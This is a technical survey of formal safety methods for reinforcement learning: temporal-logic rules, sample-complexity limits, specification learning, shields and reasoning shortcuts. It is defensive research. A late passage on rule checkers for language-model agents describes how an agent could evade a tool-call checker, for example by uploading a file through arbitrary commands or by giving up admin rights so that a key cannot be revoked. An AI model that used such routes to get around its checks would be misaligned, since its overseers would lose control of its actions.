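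A probability limit also needs a time span. A 0.1% chance of violation per step adds up to about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Over an infinite run, a violation becomes certain. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a system with random disturbances has some chance of staying safe forever only if the safe area contains a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of.

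Another option is to constrain the worst moment of a run. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) takes the safety conditions from the automaton. For each automaton state, it finds the transitions after which the task can no longer succeed, and the agent must avoid whatever triggers them. Under the badge rule, the agent must stay out of the lab in state 0 and has no restriction in state 1. A safety score is negative when the agent violates the current condition and positive otherwise. The expected minimum score over a run must stay above a threshold, normally zero, so the designer doesn't have to tune a cost budget. The team used the method on a real robot arm in a cluttered cabinet. But the expected minimum is an average over runs, so it can be above zero even when some runs are unsafe. If the minimum is 1 in 90% of runs and −1 in the rest, the average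 is 0.8, although one run in ten is unsafe.

### Rules with objects and numbers

Plain LTL has no variables. A rule about keeping one metre away from each of 50 people needs 50 propositions, and someone has to program the test behind each one. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, replace propositions with formulas about objects and numbers. Their warehouse robot has reached its parcel when

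(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ id = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

A general-purpose solver evaluates this condition, so nobody has to write new code when the parcel or the radius changes. Such a logic is too expressive to check automatically in its full form, so the team restricts it to a fragment that can still be translated into automata. They use this fragment to specify rewards, but a safety rule could take the same form. People can also inspect the formula to see what "near the parcel" means, although x, y and the weight must still be measured accurately.

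Parameters also make learning harder. If a robot arm needs a separate proposition for each place it might put a cube, dividing each of three axes into ten gives 1,000 propositions. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives each predicate a small neural network that takes the coordinates as input, so what the agent learns about one position carries over to others. It also rewards the agent for getting closer to the next subgoal, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. One of its tasks is to move a cube back and forth between two positions forever without ever carrying it to two others. In the hardest environment, these additions raised success rates from near zero to between 75% and 97%.

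### Agents that follow new formulas

*PlatoLTL* builds on *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), whose agents can carry out formulas they never saw in training. A program converts the new formula into an automaton and searches for a path through it that satisfies the formula. It then describes each step by two conditions, one to make true and one to avoid. For instance, if the automaton can advance on any of the label sets {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}, the program shortens the list to a ∧ ¬c. The agent has trained on many random sequences of such pairs, so it can attempt new combinations. It also takes later steps into account, which helps if one way of reaching the first goal would lock it in a room.

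Jackermeier and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones across a wide range of tasks. *SpecRLBench* (2026) and *Jaxolotl* (2026) provide common tests for methods of this kind, including tasks that combine goals with things to avoid.

These agents are better evidence for flexible instruction-following than for safety. Training maximises the probability of satisfying the whole formula, so never reaching the goal and crossing the forbidden zone count as equal failures. If an agent succeeds 97% of the time, the other 3% could include either kind. The condition to avoid is also only an input to the network, and nothing blocks an action that would violate it. Blocking such actions requires a separate component, such as a shield.

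### Rules about more than one run

An LTL formula applies to one trace at a time, so it cannot express a requirement that depends on comparing several traces. Suppose a hospital robot takes the east corridor when a patient is infectious and the west corridor otherwise. Anyone watching the corridors can learn the diagnosis, even though neither trip looks wrong by itself.

No LTL formula over single traces can forbid this leak while allowing all harmless behaviour. A robot that always goes east reveals nothing, and neither does one that always goes west, so the formula must accept every trip in either direction. It therefore also accepts a robot that chooses its corridor based on diagnosis, because each of that robot's trips goes either east or west.

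Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named requirements that compare several runs hyperproperties. For example, if a hospital robot must keep a diagnosis private, any two runs that differ only in the diagnosis must look the same from the corridor. Fairness requirements often compare runs too. If a robot should serve two wards equally quickly, only a comparison across many runs can show a bias. Extensions of LTL such as HyperLTL can express these requirements, but a monitor that watches one run at a time can't enforce them in general.

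A probability limit also concerns many runs, but it is easier to handle because a program can check each run separately and count how many violate the formula.

### Why no fixed number of trials is enough for "never"

The LTL formula G ¬q expresses the rule "never reach q". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no algorithm can learn to obey this rule with the usual finite-sample guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). PAC requires the learned policy to be within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

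The example has a starting state g, a safe state h and a forbidden state q. In one version of the world, action 1 leads from g to h with a small probability p, and action 2 leads from g to q with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The other version swaps the two actions. An agent that always chooses the action leading to h never reaches q, while one that always chooses the other action eventually reaches q with probability 1.

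Until the agent has left g at least once, both versions produce the same data and it can only guess. The chance of leaving g within N trials is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so any algorithm that succeeds in both versions with probability 1 − δ needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

trials. With δ = 0.1, that is 161 trials if p is 1%, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, nobody can say in advance how many trials are enough. When the agent does leave g, it may do so by entering q, so it may only learn the rule by breaking it.

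The difficulty comes from the infinite time span. If the rule were "do not reach q in the next 100 steps" and p were one in a million, even the wrong action would break it only about once in 10,000 runs, so failing to detect the danger would hardly matter. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable with a PAC guarantee if and only if its truth can always be determined within some fixed number of steps.

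Later work recovers guarantees by adding assumptions or guaranteeing less. Perez and colleagues assume a known limit on how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Such a limit can be calculated from the smallest non-zero transition probability, p_min, but it can be enormous. For 10 states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, their formula gives about 600 billion steps. Their algorithm also treats every action it hasn't tried often enough as if it led to success, which makes the agent explore. This is efficient in a simulator, but a real robot would try dangerous actions because they are unfamiliar.

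*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that needs no such knowledge. It works in stages, assuming that p_min is at least 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, while tightening its error limits at the same rate. With probability 1, it eventually produces only optimal policies. However, the stage at which this happens depends on unknown properties of the environment, so an engineer can't tell whether the current policy is optimal.

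Checking a finished policy is no easier. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, study certificates that a fixed policy will reach a target with probability 1. Such a certificate gives every state a non-negative number, such as the expected time to the target, that must fall on average at each step until the agent arrives. If progress depends on one very rare transition, then until that transition occurs, the data look the same as if progress were impossible. Akshay and colleagues prove that without further information, no algorithm can learn such a certificate or check a proposed one within a sample limit that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. An algorithm can learn a certificate if p_min is known.

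Safety engineers will usually find it most practical to give the rule a time limit, such as one working shift. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows how to certify fixed strategies over a finite time span by running them repeatedly and computing a confidence interval for the probability of success. Under the standard formula, 1,000 independent runs certify a success rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence, if no more than seven fail. The certificate doesn't cover a longer shift or a changed environment.

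### Hazards without a proposition

A formula can refer only to its propositions. If the labelling function has on_lava but nothing for acid, a walk across acid and a walk across clean floor produce the same trace, so every formula has the same truth value on both. A correct proof that the robot obeys G ¬on_lava therefore doesn't show that it avoids acid.

Some methods can refine labels that are too coarse. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must cross a middle room to reach a goal, where part of that room is a trap with no way out. The method collects failed runs and removes the trap from the area that counts as a valid halfway point. It can also shrink the area that counts as safe by removing the places visited just before a violation. Every run that satisfies the refined specification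 also satisfies the original, so these changes never loosen a rule.

The method detects the trap because the trap prevents success. It would not detect acid that damages the robot without stopping it. Similarly, when Konidaris and colleagues derived symbols from skills, they got no symbols for such hazards.

### Learning the rule from people

People often find it easier to judge examples than to write formulas, so several systems learn the formula from people's judgements. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that keeps a list of all formulas, up to a certain size, that fit the answers so far. The program picks two formulas, generates a trace that satisfies one but not the other, and asks a person whether that trace is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one formula.

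In one example, the user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no second pickup in between. The program's first formula only requires some later delivery. The program then shows the user a trace with two pickups in a row followed by one delivery, which the user rejects. With one hint in plain English, the program found the right formula after 16 labelled traces, compared with 20 without the hint. In tests on 36 target formulas, it found every one when it compared all the candidates, usually with fewer than seven questions beyond the first ten traces. In these tests, another program labelled every trace correctly, which a tired or uncertain person would not do.

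Demonstrations require less of people but are more ambiguous. If a diver steers an underwater robot around a coral reef and happens never to cross a patch of sand, "never touch coral" and "never touch sand" fit the data equally well. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having people supply the safety rule about coral. The system learns only the task from demonstrations, such as visiting a shipwreck and a school of fish. It applies the safety rule throughout learning, so the learned task never includes a sequence that breaks it.

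Recordings can also contain errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) describes a method that lets the program change up to k true-or-false values in each trace. With corrupted data, it recovers formulas closer to the correct ones than earlier methods did. This tolerance is a drawback for safety rules because a run that touches lava for one step differs from a clean run by a single value, so even k = 1 allows the program to treat a real violation as a sensor error.

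All these systems search for formulas over propositions that someone has already chosen. If a user rejects a trace because of acid, and the trace doesn't record acid, no formula can explain the rejection. At best, people could infer from contradictory answers that a proposition is missing.

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Researchers disagree more widely about how far this approach can extend. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that AI systems in high-stakes settings should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Its proposal has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the badge example, the world model would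 be the MDP, the specification would be the formula, and the verifier would be a program that searches the product for a way into state 2.

Their main argument is that tests cover only the situations someone tried, while a proof covers every situation in the model. A proof also makes its assumptions explicit, so outsiders can dispute them. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm rather than an absolute one, and the world model can include uncertainty about how the world works. A specification can be useful without capturing everything people value. For a system with a narrow job, a list of outcomes to prevent may be enough.

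Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and that for the most worrying threats nobody can write an accurate enough description or measure the starting conditions. For example, no one can calculate what an arbitrary new molecule will do in a human body. Harm is also hard to specify. There is a fairly clear test for whether a robot is in the lab, but not for whether a system manipulated someone, and a formula that uses the proposition "manipulated" is only as reliable as the test for it.

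Recent results support part of each side's case. Given a known lower limit on transition probabilities, Akshay and colleagues can learn a sound certificate from samples alone, without a handwritten model. In their experiments, certificates often remained valid even when the model was less accurate than the theory requires. These findings support Dalrymple's side, but their impossibility result supports the critics, because it shows that sampling can't establish the lower limit itself. An engineer has to know from some other source that no relevant event is rarer than, say, one in a million, which is hard to justify for an open environment such as a city street. Parts of the specification also have to come from elsewhere. Jackermeier and colleagues and Cloete and colleagues both assume they are given a correct labelling function, and Watanabe and colleagues need people to supply the safety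 rule.

On this evidence, the critics are right about systems that act freely in the world, but Dalrymple and his co-authors have the better case for systems with a limited job. A warehouse, for example, has a map, a fixed set of machines and a short list of accidents to prevent, and engineers can check the model against what happens there. The two sides disagree most about cases in between, where a model is useful but known to be incomplete. A proof can still rule out many failures in these cases, but people may mistake it for a guarantee about the world.

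## Shields that enforce a safety rule on an abstract model

The formula G ¬on_lava specifies which runs are acceptable, and a shield enforces it by checking each action before the agent carries it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) showed how to compute a shield from a safety formula and a rough model of the environment. The shield works from the first training step, so the agent doesn't need to enter the lava to learn about it. However, someone has to supply the model, and the shield is reliable only if the model is correct.

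### The safety game

The program's first input is the automaton for the safety rule, which records whether the run so far has broken the rule. Its second input is an abstraction of the environment, a finite automaton that describes which labels can follow each action. The abstraction contains no rewards or probabilities and can omit anything that doesn't affect the rule, but it must allow every sequence of labels that the real environment can produce.

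The program pairs the states of the two automata and treats the result as a game. One player chooses the agent's actions. The opponent chooses the outcomes, within the limits of the abstraction, and wins if the run ever breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the first player can avoid a violation forever, however the opponent plays. The program finds it by elimination:

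1. Remove every state in which the run has already broken the rule.
2. Remove every remaining state in which each available action could lead to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The shield then allows an action only if every possible next state lies in the winning region.

One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a water tank that holds up to 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. Its shield never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres before the valve can close. This limit follows from the elimination rather than being written into the rule.

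### A cart and a pit

A smaller example shows the elimination in full. A cart runs on a track with positions 0 to 4 and a pit at position 5, and its speed is 0, 1 or 2. At each step the cart brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, changing its speed by at most one, and then moves forward by the new speed. It also falls into the pit if the move would take it past position 5.

At position 4 and speed 2, braking lowers the speed to 1, and the cart still rolls into the pit. Holding or accelerating takes it there too. The cart hasn't broken the rule yet, but no action can save it, so step 2 removes this state. In each of the other 14 states on the track, braking leads to a state that remains, so the elimination stops. The shield allows these actions:

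| Position | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | all | all | all |
| 2 or 3 | all | brake, hold | brake |
| 4 | brake, hold | brake | none (removed) |

At position 3 and speed 2, holding the speed takes the cart into the pit, so even a one-step check would block it. At position 2 and speed 2, holding the speed takes the cart to position 4, which is still on the track, so a one-step check would allow it. The shield blocks it because the cart could no longer avoid the pit from there. It also blocks accelerating from speed 1 at position 2, which leads to the same state.

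If the designer leaves speed out of the abstraction, each position becomes one cell, and the program has to assume the worst speed possible there. At position 4 the cart might have speed 2, so even braking might end in the pit, and the program removes the cell. At position 3, braking might take the cart to position 4, so the program removes that cell too. The same argument removes positions 2, 1 and 0, so no shield exists.

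A real cart at position 0 is in no danger, since braking twice stops it from any speed. But the abstraction doesn't carry the lower speed over to the next step, so it includes impossible runs in which the cart brakes at every step and keeps rolling.

If the abstraction has one extra bit that records whether the speed is 2 or below 2, a shield exists again, and the program removes only position 4 at speed 2. But this shield blocks more than it needs to. When the speed is below 2, the abstraction doesn't distinguish 0 from 1, so the shield has to allow for 1 and never lets the cart accelerate at position 2 or 3. A cart that stops at position 2 can then never move again, although accelerating to speed 1 would be harmless.

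### What the guarantee assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards. Their proof needs all of the following:

- The rule is a safety formula.
- The abstraction allows everything the environment can do.
- The labels are correct at every step, because the shield uses them to follow the game.
- The run starts in the winning region.
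- Every action passes through the shield, and the shield stays on after training.

The paper lists the abstraction among its assumptions, but it assumes correct labels only implicitly, by defining labels as a function of the true state. A reader could easily miss this condition, which is the hardest one to meet with a camera.

If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the guarantee no longer holds. Such an event counts as a win for the agent's side in the game, since no shield can account for events outside its model. From then on, the shield blocks nothing. In the water tank, a burst pipe that drains 3 litres per second would void the guarantee in this way.

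Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and the run so far, that action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove. The real environment may not be that one. The shield with the extra speed bit meets this standard but still strands the cart at position 2.

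A learner can still find the best safe policy when a shield is in place. A learning method that converges in an ordinary MDP also converges with a shield if the learner also receives the shield's current state as input. The learner does not need this input if the latest label already determines the shield's state.

### Before or after the choice

In a longer preprint with the same title, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe two places for a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield replaces the agent's chosen action with a safe one if the choice is unsafe. The post-posed version also works with a finished policy that cannot be retrained.

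When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer can either penalize the agent for proposing it or give the agent the reward that the replacement earned. A penalty discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that they stop. If the agent gets the replacement's reward, it may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, because it isn't penalized for them. The shield therefore has to stay on in both cases. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

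The 2018 experiments used two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and a game like Pac-Man. Computing a shield took less than seven seconds in each. The car had to drive around a block without hitting the walls, using eight sensors that detect walls less than 60 pixels away. It never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one. In the Pac-Man game, the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode. In a grid world with a moving obstacle, the only agent to find the best path was one that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for rejected ones.

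These environments are small, and the abstraction was an exact model of the grid worlds. The results show that shields can speed up learning when the assumptions hold, but the experiments didn't include cases where the assumptions fail.

The 2017 preprint includes a test on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine picks up divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced that rule and another against surfacing too early without any divers. It prevented all violations without changing the agent's score. The agent learned from images of the screen, but the shield's inputs, such as depth and remaining oxygen, came directly from the simulator.

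### When the agent can't observe the whole state

Carr, Jansen and colleagues extended shields to hidden states in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023). Their method keeps a list of all the states the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. A list is winning if a single policy can keep the agent safe from every state on it. The shield allows an action only if the updated list will still be winning whatever the agent observes next.

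Suppose a camera shows only the cart's position, and the shield uses past observations to list the states the cart could be in. The distance the cart covered in the last step equals its present speed, so after one step the list contains a single state. This shield can keep the cart safe if it starts at any position except 4, where it may already be unable to stay safe. The abstraction without speed allowed no shield because it treated the speed as unknown at every step.

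The abstract model doesn't need transition probabilities. If the rule is only to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never happen. If the agent must also reach a goal with probability 1, the set of possible transitions has to be exactly right, because a transition that doesn't exist could make a dead end look as if it leads to the goal.

Carr and colleagues tested the method on six grid tasks, such as reaching a goal while avoiding a moving robot. With the learning algorithm REINFORCE, an agent without a shield broke the rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while the shielded agent never broke it. Giving unshielded agents the list of possible states often helped them learn, but they still took unsafe actions, because the list summarises the past and doesn't show where an action may lead.

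A shield doesn't direct the agent toward its goal. In the task Evade, an agent that chose at random among the allowed actions reached the goal in 8% of episodes, compared with about 1% without a shield.

### Continuous control

Cars and robot arms have continuous states and actions, and the neural networks that control them are hard to verify. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, report that the best tools of the time could not verify any of their networks within half an hour. Their system, Revel, never verifies the network. It pairs the network f with a simple backup policy g, made of linear pieces, and a set of states φ. A proof shows that g, starting anywhere in φ, keeps the system in φ and away from unsafe states. In each state s, Revel applies this rule:

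use f(s) if every state that could follow lies in φ; otherwise use g(s)

Looking one step ahead is enough, because the backup can take over safely from any state in φ. A worst-case model, written by hand for each task, determines which states could follow.

The 2018 shield stays fixed during training, but Revel improves its backup policy. It periodically fits a new backup to the network's behaviour, as closely as it can while keeping the backup provably safe, and computes a new φ. Revel outperformed a version with a fixed shield on four of ten control tasks, two of them by a wide margin. In a cruise-control task, where a car should follow another as closely as possible, the fixed shield made the car slow down early. Revel let it close the gap faster and brake later without crashing.

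Anderson and colleagues also ran DDPG, a standard deep learning method that received a penalty for violations, and CPO, which tries to keep the expected cost below a limit. Each broke the safety rule during training on eight of the ten tasks, and CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run on one of them. The paper gives no such count for Revel, whose safety depends on the proof and therefore on the handwritten models. On the eight harder tasks, computing shields took 87% of Revel's training time on average. On one task, it took about seven hours, while training the network took 16 minutes.

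### Objects in images

Some shields get their labels from images. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, start with one picture of each object that matters for safety and one picture of the background. A program pastes the objects onto the background in many positions and orientations, and a neural network learns from these scenes to locate the objects. While the agent trains, the shield checks each action against the detected positions and replaces an unsafe action with a random safe one. The agent receives the whole image, so it can learn to collect objects that the detector does not locate.

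For a vehicle heading towards a fixed obstacle, the check is a continuous version of the cart example. Let d be the detected distance, v the speed, a the proposed acceleration, B the strongest braking, T the longest time until the next decision and ε an allowance for detection errors. The shield permits a if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2vT)

This holds when the vehicle could accelerate at a for T seconds, then brake fully and still stop in time. At 10 metres per second, with B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, a vehicle holding its speed covers 1 metre before the next decision and needs 10 more to stop, so d − ε must be more than 11 metres. If ε is half a metre, the detected distance must exceed 11.5 metres. Hunt and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, to prove that such rules prevent collisions.

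They compared the shielded agent with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a shield. The figures are medians over at least four runs:

| Task | Unsafe actions without shield | Unsafe actions with shield | Final reward without shield | Final reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses, avoid circles | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow a car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
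| Clean up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The task with crosses and circles is a new version of Garnelo and colleagues' game. Here the symbolic part contains only the agent and the circles, because crosses don't affect safety. In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes that the agent can clean up for extra reward, so the reward encourages collisions, but the shield blocks them regardless of the reward.

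The guarantee assumes that the detector finds every relevant object and misplaces none by more than ε. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues called their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems" in the 2020 preprint, but in the published version (2021) they call the one about the detector strong. They concede that no method exists for verifying such a bound, and that there is no convincing evidence that it covers all the ways detectors fail. The later assessment is right, because if the detector overlooks an obstacle entirely, the shield has no distance to check, and a larger ε doesn't help. The perfect record in the table comes from visually simple games whose objects look like the pictures used for training, so it is weak evidence of how the shield would perform on a street.

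### Blocking too much

Shields often block harmless actions because they apply the "assume the worst" remedy from the corridor example to every cell. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) describes an object that circles a round obstacle at a constant distance and never touches it. With a coarse square grid, some point in a cell leads to a cell that touches the obstacle, so the program removes the first cell too. The removals continue until no cells remain, as happened with the cart without speed.

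A finer grid can solve this, but the number of cells grows quickly. Brorholt and colleagues change the coordinates instead. If the grid uses angle and distance from the centre, each orbit stays in one row of cells, and the program removes only the cells that touch the obstacle. For a bouncing ball that a controller has to keep in motion, they replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in free flight:

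E = mgp + ½mv²

Here m is the ball's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, p the height and v the velocity. A grid over energy and velocity needed 650 cells instead of 520,000, and the computation took 1.3 seconds instead of 19 minutes. A grid over energy and height failed completely, because energy and height don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

The choice of coordinates also affects how well the agent does its task. In a satellite task, where the agent collects rewards while avoiding several obstacles, its return was 1.123 without a shield, 0.786 with a shield based on a square grid, and 1.499 with a shield based on angle and distance. The square-grid shield wrongly closed off a large area around the central obstacle.

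In these computations, the program samples points in every cell to work out which cells can follow each other, so it could miss a dangerous point. A method with guaranteed bounds took 41 hours on the original grid for the ball.

Carr and colleagues tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes, either by switching it off at once or by applying it with a gradually falling probability.

| Training with REINFORCE | Violations during training | Violations after training |
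|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

The agent had evidently learned most of the shield's restrictions during the gradual change. This does not guarantee that it will always follow them, and Carr and colleagues recommend this approach only where a violation would be unfortunate rather than critical.

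A designer who accepts a small risk can also block only actions whose probability of leading to a violation exceeds a limit. The abstraction must then include probabilities, which can become wrong when the policy changes, as in the corridor example. Where violations are unacceptable, it is better to improve the abstraction or, as in Revel, update the backup policy. Both reduce unnecessary blocking and keep the worst-case check.

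### Rule checkers for language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model acts by calling tools, for instance to send an email, edit a file or run a command. A rule checker can sit between the model and the tools, in the position of a post-posed shield. Its propositions concern the tool's name, the call's arguments, the user's permissions and the calls so far. Suppose an office assistant must not email a customer file outside the company before a manager approves. This rule has the same form as the badge rule, so the same kind of three-state automaton can enforce it.

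Grounding is easier here than with camera images because the checker can read the recipient's address and the file's location directly from the call. If the company's records are correct and every email passes through the checker, the rule holds even if someone tricks the model into trying to break it.

The second condition is easy to violate. If the agent can also run arbitrary commands, it could upload the file to a website instead of emailing it, or copy the customer data into a new file that the checker doesn't recognise. Whether a rule about named tools limits the harm depends on what else the agent can do.

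Many requirements concern what a message means, not the form of a call. No field in an email shows whether it is misleading or reveals a secret in paraphrase. A checker can use a second language model to judge this, but then the proposition comes from a classifier that makes mistakes. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of harmful calls and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and one call in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 calls, it would stop 95 harmful ones, miss 5 and block 999 harmless ones. More than nine in ten blocked calls would be harmless, and a user who has to review them all may start approving them without reading.

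Checking calls one at a time also misses states like position 4 at speed 2. Suppose a temporary access key must never stay active for more than an hour, and only an administrator can cancel it. An agent creates a key and then gives up its administrator rights. Both calls comply with the rule, but afterwards the agent can no longer cancel the key in time. To block the second call, the checker needs a model of how permissions change, and it has to solve the same kind of game as in the cart example. Such a model is feasible for a company's own permission system. On the open internet, where a call can have effects that nobody has listed, no one can write an abstraction that is both complete and precise enough to leave the agent useful.

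## Whether learned symbols mean what the safety rule intends

A shield can check every action and still let a robot walk into lava if the network that computes on_lava has learned to recognise something else. Labelling thousands of images by hand is expensive, so many systems train their symbols indirectly. People write a rule, and a network learns whatever symbols make the rule's output match the observed outcomes. Sometimes the symbols have the wrong meanings even though every output is correct, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

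### Correct decisions from wrong symbols

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network estimates the probability that each is present in the camera image, and a logical layer applies the rule to these estimates. The training data pair each image with the correct decision, "stop" or "go", but don't label the pedestrians or the lights.

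If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Swapping the two estimates also gives 0.92. Training compares only this final number with the correct decision, so a network that recognises pedestrians scores no better than one that labels every pedestrian as a red light. Adding images of every combination of lights and pedestrians would not change this.

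The confusion becomes dangerous when a new rule treats pedestrians and red lights differently. For example, a rule might let an ambulance in an emergency pass a red light if no pedestrian is on the road. If the network reports a pedestrian as a red light, the ambulance drives on. A formal proof would not reveal the error, because a verifier can correctly prove that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true without checking whether the symbol is true when a person is on the road.

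Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, survey the theory of such errors. Let g be the true facts in a scene, α(g) the symbols that the network reports for them, and β the rule, which turns symbols into an output. The map α is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one combination of facts and still satisfies

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training

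The number of shortcuts is the number of maps that satisfy this condition, minus one for the intended map. It grows quickly with the number of combinations of facts that lead to the same output. If the network can learn any map, a group of M such combinations multiplies the number of fitting maps by Mᴹ. In the driving example, three of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light lead to "stop" and one leads to "go", which gives 3³ × 1¹ = 27 fitting maps, 26 of them shortcuts. Unlike random labelling errors, a shortcut can be perfectly consistent, so repeating a measurement or averaging over many images doesn't expose it.

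### Lava and acid

A smaller example shows which shortcuts are dangerous. Every square is floor, lava or acid, and a network assigns it one of three symbols with the same names. The rule forbids both lava and acid, and the learner sees only whether each step was a violation. There are 3³ = 27 ways to assign the symbols. Floor must keep its own symbol, because that is the only one the rule permits. Lava squares and acid squares can each get either "lava" or "acid", so 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 assignments fit all the data.

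As long as the rule forbids both hazards, the four assignments are equally safe, because the robot stays off lava and acid under each. Marconato and colleagues make the general point that shortcuts don't matter when the only aim is correct outputs that comply with the rule. In particular, a pure renaming, which swaps the hazards' names but still distinguishes them, does no harm within one task.

Now the designer adds an exception that allows acid when the robot wears boots. The robot puts on boots, and the network keeps the symbols it learned before.

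| Assignment | Lava square gets | Acid square gets | Lava with boots | Acid with boots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | "lava" | "acid" | forbidden | allowed |
| Swap | "acid" | "lava" | allowed | forbidden |
| All acid | "acid" | "acid" | allowed | allowed |
| All lava | "lava" | "lava" | forbidden | forbidden |

Two of the three wrong assignments now let the robot walk into lava. The third keeps it safe but needlessly forbids acid. The original training record doesn't show which of the four assignments the network has learned.

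### Neural reward machines

In reinforcement learning, rewards train the symbols. A hand-built reward machine needs a labelling function that somebody has already written or trained. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) keep the hand-written automaton but let the agent learn the labelling function from its rewards.

An ordinary automaton jumps from one state to another, which gives a neural network no gradient to learn from. Umili and colleagues therefore replace each jump with a calculation on probabilities. A network called the grounder looks at the observation at time t and gives each symbol i a probability p_t[i]. The automaton's state is also a list of probabilities, q_t. Each symbol has a transition table M_i, and a table R gives the reward for each automaton state:

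q_t = Σ p_t[i] · q_{t−1} M_i

r_t = q_t R

The sum runs over the symbols, and r_t is a list of probabilities for the possible rewards.

For example, an automaton might have two states, "fine" and "violated", with lava leading permanently to "violated". If the grounder gives lava a probability of 0.1 at the first step and 0.5 at the second, the probability of still being in "fine" is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the rewards show that the agent did not violate the rule, the training loss is −log 0.45 ≈ 0.80, and reducing it lowers the lava probability for both observations. If they show a violation, training raises both probabilities, although the final reward doesn't show which observation contained the lava. Rewards after each step help to distinguish the two observations.

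The agent and the grounder learn together. The agent receives the estimated automaton state along with each observation, so it can track what it has already done. At regular intervals, the program trains the grounder on recorded episodes by comparing the predicted rewards with the real ones. Umili and colleagues found that the grounder learned too little from rewards given only at the end of a task. They instead used rewards that rise as the automaton gets closer to its goal, so the designer must supply a more informative signal.

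The experiments used a grid with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava square. The agent saw either its coordinates or a small picture. It earned nearly as much reward as an agent given the correct labelling function, particularly when it saw coordinates, and generally much more than an agent with a recurrent network, a standard neural network with memory. These results are good evidence that the symbols helped the agent learn, but weaker evidence that the symbols were correct, because an agent can earn the same reward by using a shortcut.

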